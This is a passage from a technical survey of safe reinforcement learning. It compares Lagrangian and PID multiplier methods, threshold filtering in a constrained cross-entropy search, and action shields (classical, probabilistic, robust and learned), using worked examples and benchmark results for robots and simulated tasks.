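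If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the right λ and the right gains also become ten times as large. Stooke and colleagues therefore also rescale the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. With this correction, training ran almost identically across a hundredfold range of reward scales. Wen and Topcu's rule doesn't need the correction, because multiplying the rewards by 10 changes neither the ranking nor the relative weights in the refit, unless the designer has exponentiated the rewards first.

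Later results with PID control are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the basic and PID versions, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the PID version had a slightly lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7), but the worst 1% of its rollouts had costs of 83 or more, compared with 64 or more for the basic version.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID gains rarely carry over from one task to another. Their controller estimates and cancels disturbances while steering the cost towards a target that falls smoothly from its starting level to the threshold. They report 74% fewer violations in the best case. With a constant target, their formula is a PID update, so the improvement probably comes from the moving target and their rule for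 setting the gains. By design, the moving target allows violations early in training, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real robot.

### Ranking the same batch with a multiplier

In the second batch of the worked example, where d = 5, a penalty can favor a candidate that the filter would reject. The best feasible candidate has a cost of 4.9 and a reward of 9, and the one just over the limit has a cost of 5.2 and a reward of 12. If the search subtracts λ times the excess cost from the reward, the infeasible candidate scores 12 − 0.2λ and the feasible one still scores 9. The infeasible one ranks higher when λ is below 15. Above 15, the best feasible candidate ranks first in the whole batch, as it does under the filter.

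Unlike this penalty, the Lagrangian also rewards candidates for costs below the limit. The best feasible candidate gains 0.1λ for being 0.1 below the limit, so it overtakes the infeasible one at λ = 10. But the safest candidate in the batch, with a cost of 2.0 and a reward of 3, gains 3λ and beats the best feasible candidate once λ exceeds about 2.1. The infeasible candidate ranks first for λ below about 2.8 and the safest one ranks first above that, so no value of λ ranks the best feasible candidate first.

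Penalising only the excess cost thus seems better, and a sampling search can do this easily. Gradient methods usually avoid this penalty because it depends on the average cost of whole rollouts and cannot be written as a sum of fixed per-step rewards. The Lagrangian, by contrast, splits into a reward of r − λc for each step, which any reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise.

### A policy that no multiplier selects

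The same thing happens in a simpler case with three policies and a threshold of 5.

| Policy | Cost | Reward | Score at λ = 0.5 | At λ = 1 | At λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The Lagrangian scores each policy by its reward minus λ times its cost. B scores higher than A only if λ is below 0.75, and higher than C only if λ is above about 1.17. No λ satisfies both conditions, so a search that maximises the Lagrangian returns A or C. Filtering by the safety threshold discards C, and ranking by reward then selects B over A.

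However, the designer could flip a coin before each rollout and run A or C. This mixture has an average cost of 5 and an average reward of 5. It is feasible and has an average reward 2 higher than B's, but it incurs a cost of 10 in half its rollouts.

The choice between B and the mixture depends on what the threshold represents. If the cost is wear on a fleet of robots and 5 is the maintenance budget per run, the mixture is better, and the filter gives up reward for nothing. If 5 is the damage that a robot can survive in one run, the mixture destroys the robot half the time, while B never does, assuming its cost is 4 on every run.

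The filter does not guarantee this protection. A candidate that randomly behaved like A in half its rollouts and like C in the other half would have a measured cost of 5, so it would pass the filter and rank above B, even though the filter rejects C on its own. To rule out the mixture in every form, the designer has to constrain the cost of each rollout or the probability of a high-cost one.

### When duality holds

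The A, B, C example seems to contradict a theorem in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove there that maximising the Lagrangian over policies and then minimising the result over λ gives the highest reward of any feasible policy, so the difference between the two values, called the duality gap, is zero. In the example, adding 5λ to the scores gives the full Lagrangian. Its maximum over the three policies is lowest at λ = 1, where it is 5. The best single feasible policy, B, earns only 3, so the gap is 2.

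The theorem allows every policy, including randomised ones, and the coin flip between A and C earns exactly 5, which closes the gap. The proof shows that, for any two policies, a randomised policy can achieve any pair of average reward and cost on the line between theirs. The curve of best reward against threshold therefore never bends upwards, and each point on it corresponds to some λ.

Rewards and costs must also be bounded, and some policy must satisfy the limit by some margin (Slater's condition). This margin limits how large λ has to be. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) restates a lemma that the best multiplier is at most 1 divided by the margin. Without scaling the rewards, the same argument bounds λ by the reward that the safe policy gives up, divided by its margin. For the robot near the stairwell at d = 1, the detour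 earns 20 less than the best mixture and has a margin of 0.5, so λ is at most 40, which is also the value it cycled around.

A limit of zero violations fails Slater's condition, which requires a policy strictly below the limit, because no policy can have fewer than zero violations. The multiplier can then never decrease, and neither can the adjustable safety margin of Ma and colleagues in the Car-Racing task. A filter can still test for zero violations, although few candidates may pass.

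Neural networks cannot represent every policy, which reopens the gap a little. Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by:

(reward bound + λ × cost bound) × ε / (1 − γ)

ε measures how far the network's action probabilities may be from those of any desired policy, and γ is the discount factor. With both bounds at 1, λ = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2, out of a largest possible total reward of 100. But they caution that the usual networks do not have a small ε for all policies, since they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A network of this kind cannot choose evenly between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

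### The right price without the right policy

Even with no gap, knowing the best λ may not reveal the best policy. At λ = 1, A, C and every mixture of them score the same, so the scores don't identify the even split as the best. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer regions and as much of the rest as possible in the middle. The best policy picks at random between the two moves allowed in each place. Under almost any weights, the agent either ignores a region or never leaves one, and the one pair of weights that would work gives every policy the same score.

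When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained a constrained agent with gradient steps, the Lagrange multipliers kept rising and falling, and the policy kept switching from one extreme to the other. The agent met the requirements on average over time, but not at any single moment. They conclude that one cannot stop training at some point and use the current policy.

To fix this, they train one policy that takes λ as an additional input, and they keep updating λ after training, while the agent is in use. They prove that the long-run averages then satisfy the constraints with probability 1 and that the average reward is close to the best. In a test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met the requirements. The guarantee applies to long-run averages, so it suits patrol duties better than collision avoidance.

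Another solution is to save policies during training and pick one at random before each rollout. This recovers the mixture but requires storing many networks. A designer who wants one fixed policy can instead filter the saved policies by their cost on fresh rollouts and choose the feasible one with the highest reward. In the stairwell example, this filter would select the detour.

### What the benchmarks found

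According to Stooke and colleagues, simple Lagrangian algorithms matched or outperformed CPO in the first comparison on Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019. *GUARD* (2023) also found Lagrangian methods the safest overall, ahead of those based on CPO, although they struggled to earn reward with robot arms.

These rankings provide little evidence of how hard it is to get a Lagrangian method to work on a new task. *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation of the widely used software library OmniSafe, warns that a high starting value or learning rate for λ can lead to low reward, and that a low one can lead to broken constraints. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this sensitivity in 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks. They first trained policies with 25 fixed values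 of λ from 0.1 to 10 to map the trade-off between reward and cost. They then compared the best fixed value for a given limit with the basic update and a PID update, using two limits per task and ten runs per setting.

No method was best in every case. The basic update kept the average cost over the ten runs within the limit in 12 of the 16 combinations of task and limit, while the fixed value and the PID update each did so in 9. Some averages were only slightly over the limit, such as a cost of 25.5 at a limit of 25, but others were far over. Each cell below gives reward and then cost.

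| Task and limit | Best fixed λ | Basic update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot to goal, limit 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| Point robot to goal, limit 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Hopper, limit 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 |
| Ant, limit 25 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 |

The poor PID results are weak evidence against PID control in general, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of gains, with no derivative term and with K_P = 0.0001, whereas Stooke and colleagues used 0.25 and 1 in their main tests. The variation between runs matters more, because on several tasks a method with an acceptable average still produced individual policies over the limit. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

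The best λ also varies with the task. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest tested λ that kept the average reward above 75% of its unpenalized level was 1 in a simple grid world, 10 in two of the other environments and 30 in the remaining two.

Tight limits reduce reward especially sharply. Liu and colleagues trained TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO with different cost targets on the harder Point task and found that the reward dropped dramatically when the target was small. They used a target of 10 in their main comparison, while their own planner rejected any plan with a predicted violation. In the table above, the point robot's reward under the basic update similarly fell from 22.8 to 6.6 when the limit went from 25 to 10.

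Part of this drop is probably due to the task and would affect any method. Spoor and colleagues' fixed-λ policies show how much reward is available at each cost, and on several tasks reward falls steeply as cost is reduced at the low end. If a filter and a Lagrangian method are compared at different cost limits, the difference in their rewards therefore reflects the limits as well as the quality of the methods.

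*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) notes that the Lagrangian method often violates constraints during training because the current λ may favour an unsafe policy. Filtering has the same weakness when it runs candidates in the real environment.

### Which comparisons isolate the filter

To find out whether filtering beats a multiplier, an experiment has to keep everything else the same. Few do, as the main comparisons show.

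| Comparison | Same model or simulator for both | Same search for both | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: filter and penalised planner | yes | yes | fixed |
| Roldan Sanchez and colleagues: filter and penalised planner | yes | yes | fixed |
| Huang and colleagues: filter and trained policy | yes | no | adjusted |
| Liu and colleagues: filter and TRPO-Lagrangian | no | no | adjusted |
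| Ma and colleagues: filter with margin and PPO-Lagrangian | no | no | adjusted |

The first two rows give good evidence that a filter is safer than a fixed penalty in short-horizon planning. Even there, Liu and colleagues changed one other setting, the discount factor for later violations, which was 0.98 per step for the penalised planner and 0.4 for the filter. This probably matters little, because the factor affects the filter only when every plan in a batch is unsafe.

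The comparisons in the last two rows don't separate the effect of filtering from that of planning. The planners used a learned model to plan each action, while the Lagrangian methods trained a policy directly from experience. A planner that used a multiplier instead of a filter might have needed just as few real steps. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, both methods had a world model, but only the filtering method planned at every step.

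No row combines the same search with an adjusted multiplier, the test a reviewer of Wen and Topcu's paper requested in 2018. The A, B, C case suggests that the results would differ when the best feasible policy lies between a very safe one and a very rewarding one. The multiplier version should alternate between those two, while the filter should keep choosing the policy in the middle.

### What gradients gain in large networks

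The strongest reason to prefer a Lagrangian method is network size. Spoor and colleagues' policies had two hidden layers of 512 units, with 262,144 weights between these layers alone. The network in Wen and Topcu's navigation experiments had about 2,800 weights in total.

Suppose a search draws 100 candidates from a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, and only one direction in parameter space affects the score. The best 20 candidates lie on average 1.4 standard deviations along that direction, which is the useful part of the update. They differ randomly in all other directions, and averaging them does not fully cancel these differences. The remaining random movement is about 8 times as large as the useful part with 2,800 parameters, and about 80 times as large with 262,144.

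Gradient methods also learn more from each rollout. They use information from every action to adjust the weights, while the sampling search measures one reward and one cost per candidate. Spoor and colleagues trained each policy for 35 million steps and updated it every 20,000, for 1,750 rounds of updates. With ten 1,000-step rollouts per candidate, the sampling search could test 3,500 candidates in the same 35 million steps, or 35 rounds of 100.

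This calculation may understate how well sampling works. Random movement in directions that do not affect behaviour does no harm, and large networks may have many such directions. The good results of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* on language models support this view. Gradients also have less of an advantage when costs are discontinuous or depend on the whole history.

### Methods between filtering and pricing

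Some methods use gradients to improve the reward but keep a hard test for safety. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) introduces one such method, SCPO, for constraints that a designer can measure but not differentiate. SCPO needs a controller that is already safe, and uses a neural network to add a correction to its actions. The network outputs zero at first, so the first policy is exactly the safe controller. Each round then has four steps.

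1. Compute an ordinary gradient step for the objective, ignoring safety.
2. Run the policy with the resulting weights and measure its safety.
3. Use this measurement and those of recent updates to estimate which nearby weights are safe, and move to the safe point closest to the gradient step.
4. Run the policy with the new weights. If it is unsafe, make the estimate more cautious and repeat step 3.

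Suppose the limit is 5, the current policy costs 4, and the full gradient step gives a policy that costs 6. If the cost rose linearly between the two, it would reach the limit halfway. Because the cost may curve upwards in between, SCPO adds an allowance for curvature and takes only the part of the step that appears safe, which is about 37% for a step of length 1 and a curvature constant of 1. Wen and Topcu's rule would count the full step as one infeasible candidate and discard it, given enough feasible ones.

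The projection also scales well, because its size depends on the number of stored updates and constraints, not the number of weights. Cao and colleagues prove that every policy the method accepts is safe if the first policy is safe, each projection succeeds, and the curvature allowance is large enough. In practice, "safe" means safe in a chosen set of test scenarios.

Cao and colleagues tested SCPO on two small problems. In the first, a network had to fit a wavy curve that exceeded 1.4 in size while keeping its own output within that limit. The network trained with SCPO followed the curve where it could and flattened out at the limit, while the one trained with a penalty of weight 1 broke the limit. They tried no other weight, so this is little evidence about how a tuned or adjusted multiplier would perform. In the second, a controller imitated an expert that the researchers had designed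 to be harmful. It moved towards the expert's behaviour but could still bring the system to rest from the states where the safe controller could.

SCPO has two drawbacks that matter for robots. It can move only along combinations of recent updates, so it may stop improving when every such combination leads towards the safety limit. It also runs the unprojected gradient step to measure how safe it is. This means SCPO tries some unsafe policies, although it accepts only safe ones, so this step should be run in a simulator.

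*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) aims to keep the policy within the cost limit during training. It predicts the cost in a learned model and adds a penalty that grows without bound as the predicted cost approaches the limit. On Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles, its algorithm, CERL, was the only one of three to stay within the limit throughout training. LAMBDA, an older world-model method that uses a Lagrange multiplier, and CPO took about 1.5 million steps to come within the limit.

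## Comparison with shields that block unsafe actions

A shield checks each action just before the agent takes it, and blocks or replaces the action if it could lead to harm. The filter in the constrained cross-entropy method accepts or rejects a whole policy based on its average cost over several rollouts. Suppose the robot near the stairwell is allowed accidents in at most 5% of rollouts, and one policy makes a fatal turn in 10% of them. The filter would discard that policy, including whatever it does well in the other 90%, while a shield would keep the policy and override only the turn. If the policy made the turn in 4% of rollouts, the filter would accept it and the accidents would continue at that rate, but a shield would still prevent them.

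### A harmless step with no safe way on

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) defines a winning state as one from which some strategy keeps the agent safe in every possible outcome. A shield is a strategy, usually one that allows several actions, that keeps every run from a winning state safe. It therefore has to block any action that could lead out of the winning states, even if nothing bad happens immediately.

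Suppose a cart moves one column to the right at every step and either stays in its row or shifts one row up or down. In column 4, only row 1 is safe.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | winning | winning | winning | exit |
| Row 2 | winning | winning | winning | stairwell |
| Row 3 | start (winning) | winning | losing | stairwell |
| Row 4 | winning | losing | losing | stairwell |

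The losing cells can be found by working backwards from the stairwell. Every move from rows 3 and 4 of column 3 ends in the stairwell, so both cells are losing. From row 4 of column 2, the cart can reach only those two cells, so that cell is losing too. The shield therefore blocks a move down at the start, although the cart would not fall until two steps later. A check of only the next two cells would have allowed the move. A filter on short action plans can similarly miss a hazard beyond the end of the plan.

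### Building a shield from a rule and a model

Topcu also worked on the best-known construction of shields for reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes this construction, which computes the shield in four steps before learning starts.

1. Write the safety rule as an automaton, a small machine that changes state with each event and enters an error state as soon as a run breaks the rule.
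2. Write a second automaton that describes what the environment can do in response to each action. This abstraction may be coarse, but it must include everything that can really happen.
3. Combine the two into a game. At each step, the environment picks an observation and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the rule's automaton reaches its error state.
4. Solve the game for the winning states. The shield allows an action only if it leads to a winning state whatever the environment does next.

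"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" uses the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before the controller may close it again, so the shield forbids opening it above level 93. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres, so when the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. The game used to compute the shield has 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

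A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe, so it also works with a policy that no longer learns. The agent may submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield then executes the first safe one.

In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. It moved 3 pixels and could turn at most 7.5 degrees per step, which gives a turning radius of about 23 pixels. The shield took 2 seconds to compute, and its only input was a list of the walls less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

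### Shields that allow some risk

A classical shield blocks every action that has any chance of leading to harm. On a robot whose wheels can slip, that may rule out most actions. Probabilistic shields allow a limited risk, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard version, the δ-shield, does not limit the total risk. A δ-shield blocks an action only if it raises the probability of eventual harm by more than a set amount. Suppose a route offers ten shortcuts, each with a 2% chance of an accident, and the shield allows increases of up to 2 percentage points. All ten shortcuts are then allowed, and the total risk of taking them is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

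Heck and colleagues also prove that, in general, no shield can both keep the risk within such a limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose chance sends a robot left or right with equal probability. On either side it can act cautiously, with no risk, or recklessly, with certain harm, and the risk limit is 50%. A policy that is reckless on only one side meets the limit, but a policy that is reckless on both always causes harm. When the robot is on the left, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. If the shield allows recklessness on both sides, it is unsafe, and if it blocks recklessness on either side, it interferes with a safe policy. A filter avoids this problem because its rollouts cover both sides.

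The shield commits to the risky choices it allows by keeping a record of them, and it adds a new one only if the worst combination of allowed choices stays within the limit. It can build this record from a log or during operation, but during operation it can update the record only after a rollout ends. The table shows how such shields performed on two simulated drone deliveries with a limit of 20%, for an agent that ignored safety.

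| Shield | Small task: probability of harm | Actions allowed | Large task: probability of harm | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| δ-shield | 24.0% | 100% | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Committed, built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% | 19.7% | 73.3% |
| Committed, built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% | 74.3% |

The δ-shield had no effect on the small task. On the large task, it was safe and allowed more actions than the shields with a safety guarantee. Designers therefore cannot rely on it, although it can work well.

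*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids the dilemma by having the agent set a risk budget for each possible next state before each step. A state's risk budget is the highest probability of harm still allowed from there. The average of the next states' budgets, weighted by how likely each state is, must not exceed the current budget, and no state's budget may be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state. In the left-right example, the agent can assign 100% to the left and 0% to the right, or the reverse, but not 100% to both.

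If the model is correct, the shield keeps the probability of harm within the limit during and after training, and the best safe policy remains available. In tests with limits between 0.1% and 5%, the shielded agent stayed safe throughout and earned more reward than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. It learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO on most tasks, and much more slowly where the agent had to find a bridge across lava.

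### Shields without a known model

Three later shields relax the need for a known model. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate the model from samples, with an exact binomial interval for the probability of each transition. The shield must keep the risk within the limit for every combination of values in these intervals.

This makes the shield very cautious when data is scarce. Suppose there are 1,000 possible transitions and all the intervals must hold together with 95% confidence. If an action never led into the stairwell in 100 samples, its true probability of doing so could still be 10%. With 10,000 samples, the bound falls to 0.1%. The tests used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built on plain estimates often broke the limit when samples were few, while the robust shields kept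 it. On a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit. Each evaluation used only 15 rollouts, so the proof is better evidence of safety than the measured rates are. The samples cover every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so it matters that they came from a simulator.

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses no model and limits the average cost, as the constrained cross-entropy method does. A learned critic estimates the lowest future cost possible after each action. If the agent's proposed mix of actions is over budget, the shield blends in the action with the lowest estimate. With a budget of 0.5, a proposal that costs 0.8 on average and a backup action that costs 0.2, the shield uses the backup half the time. The bound on the average cost depends on the critic's accuracy, and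 the proof that the best policy remains available covers only deterministic environments.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) scores the safety of whole behaviours, such as driving to the next junction. Hand-written rules give the probability that a single step is safe, and a critic learns the probability that every step of the behaviour will be safe. Ten steps that are each 99% safe make a behaviour that is about 90% safe. The shield makes risky behaviours less likely but does not forbid them. If the policy is equally likely to choose a behaviour that is 90% safe and one that is 10% safe, the shield changes the odds to nine to one in favour of the safer behaviour.

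On a map where the agent's last move repeated by accident 30% of the time, this shield led to 75% fewer violations than one that checked single steps. On a larger map, it led to 83% fewer than a Lagrangian method that chose among the same behaviours. The single-step shield also led to few violations there, but its agent never learned to reach the goal. In both comparisons, the critic learned while the agent trained. Training the critic beforehand reduced violations further.

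| Shield | Guarantee | Knowledge required | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | probability of harm within the limit | full model | 87,000 states |
| Risk budget | probability of harm within the limit | model of everything relevant to safety | over 100,000 states |
| Robust | the same, with a stated confidence | samples for every action in every state, and either the possible transitions or their smallest probability | Pacman |
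| ProSh | average cost within a bound that depends on the critic's error | none in advance | standard safe-learning benchmarks |
| Behaviour scores | none | one-step safety rules and a fixed set of behaviours | grid of 43 × 43 cells |

### Correcting a generative robot policy

A robot trained on demonstrations may meet an obstacle that none of them contained. In *CS-Pi*, Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026) compare ways to enforce a new constraint without retraining. Their policy is a flow-matching model, a neural network that turns random noise into a short sequence of robot motions called a chunk. The simplest method, rejection sampling, draws chunks until one is safe. It works like the threshold filter without the ranking by reward, and both work poorly when safe candidates are rare.

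Projection instead moves an unsafe chunk to the nearest safe one. This is fast, but the altered motion may no longer complete the task. Barrier-function methods correct the chunk while the network is still generating it, using a function that marks the edge of the safe region.

CS-Pi combines projection with redrawing. It projects the chunk, mixes in noise, and uses the network to turn the mixture into a new chunk, repeating until a chunk is safe. The projected chunk makes up k / (k + d) of the mixture, where d is the distance projection moved it. With k = 50, that share is 91% for a chunk that moved by 5 and 50% for one that moved by 50. After a large correction, the new chunk can therefore differ more from the projected one, for example by passing the obstacle on the other side.

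The main simulated test had 150 tasks in which a robot arm had to take a cube from a shelf among new obstacles. Safe success means finishing the task without a collision, and compute is the number of times the network ran per task.

| Method | Safe success | Collisions | Network runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 3.3% | 80.0% | 240 |
| Rejection, up to 100 draws | 34.7% | 38.7% | 8,745 |
| Projection | 55.3% | 6.0% | 240 |
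| SafeDiffuser (barrier function) | 13.3% | 19.3% | 240 |
| SafeFlowMatcher (barrier function) | 44.7% | 8.0% | 432 |
| CS-Pi | 81.3% | 3.3% | 271 |

CS-Pi and projection had similar collision rates, so most of the gap between them comes from how often they finished the task. Projection often moved the arm away from the cube as well as the obstacle. The ranking was different on a simpler two-dimensional navigation task. SafeDiffuser succeeded safely in 100% of runs with 92 network evaluations per run, compared with 99% and 283 for CS-Pi, and 79% and about 74,000 for rejection.

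On a real robot arm picking up an apple, CS-Pi succeeded safely in 11 of 20 trials, projection in 8 and the unconstrained policy in 2. CS-Pi's lead over projection could easily be due to chance. CS-Pi took 0.143 seconds per step, compared with 0.099 for projection.

None of these methods computes winning states. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that CS-Pi cannot recover if a chunk is safe but has no safe continuation, which is the cart's situation after moving down. They also have no proof that the loop ends with a safe chunk. CS-Pi can fall back on plain projection after a set number of attempts.

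### Filter and shield on four points

| | Filter on policies | Classical shield | Risk-budget shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety during training | none, since infeasible candidates have to run | no violations | risk within the limit |
| Knowledge required | rollouts only | safety rule and a cautious model | safety rule and transition probabilities |
| Type of limit | usually average cost per rollout | every step | probability over a whole rollout |
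| Lost reward | good parts of rejected policies | every action with any risk | little, but slower learning |

The first two rows are related because any method needs prior knowledge to make training safe, including the shield-free method by Vignola and colleagues.

The type of limit also affects how much reward each method gives up. The filter accepts the stairwell robot that violates the rule in 63% of its rollouts, since its average is within the limit, whereas a classical shield allows no avoidable violation. If only the average matters, though, the shield is too strict. The ProSh paper gives a small example where the best policy takes a risky action half the time and exactly meets a cost limit of 0.5. A classical shield blocks the risky action and loses all the reward from it, while a filter would accept the policy.

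### A wrong model and a dependent policy

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but they argue that some knowledge of which actions are unsafe is unavoidable, and that an approximate model is enough if it errs on the side of caution. The water tank's abstraction, for instance, contains only ranges for the flows. If the inflow could reach 3 litres per second instead of 2, however, opening the valve at level 93 could add 9 litres and overflow the tank, even though the shield approved it. The robust shield replaces guessed ranges with measured ones. A designer can also detect some errors in a classical shield's abstraction, because any observation that the abstraction rules out proves it wrong, but this warning may come too late to prevent an accident.

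The other main objection is that an agent may come to rely on correction. If a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action and the agent credits the reward to its original choice, it has no reason to avoid that choice. The finished policy may then steer towards a wall and rely on the shield to turn the car. Penalising corrected choices discourages this, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that unsafe actions may still remain in the final policy, so the shield must stay on after training. The penalty can also reduce reward. On one of their grids, the only agent to find the best route submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for corrections. Keeping the shield on is a reasonable answer where it runs reliably, but a weak one where a sensor fault could disable it while the policy keeps driving.

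### Filtering shielded policies

A designer can combine the two methods by running every candidate from the constrained cross-entropy method behind a shield. The shield enforces rules that no rollout may break, such as staying out of the stairwell, while the filter limits average quantities such as energy use or wear. If the shield's model is right, the search can run even unsafe candidates on a real robot without breaking those rules. The measured reward and cost then describe the policy and shield together, so the final test and the deployed robot need the same shield.

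The filter can also reduce dependence on the shield if the designer counts the shield's corrections and sets the safety threshold at, say, one per rollout. Early candidates may all exceed the threshold, but the search would rank them by number of corrections and move towards policies that need fewer. The shield still prevents harm during the search, so the filter can compare candidates by their near misses instead of by accidents.

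When planning in a learned model, the filter can require each plan to end in a winning state as well as meet the cost threshold. The cart's plan to move down would then fail even with a horizon of one step. *LS3* uses its safe set the same way, but builds it from earlier successful runs, whereas winning states require a model of the hazards and cover safe situations that the robot has never visited.
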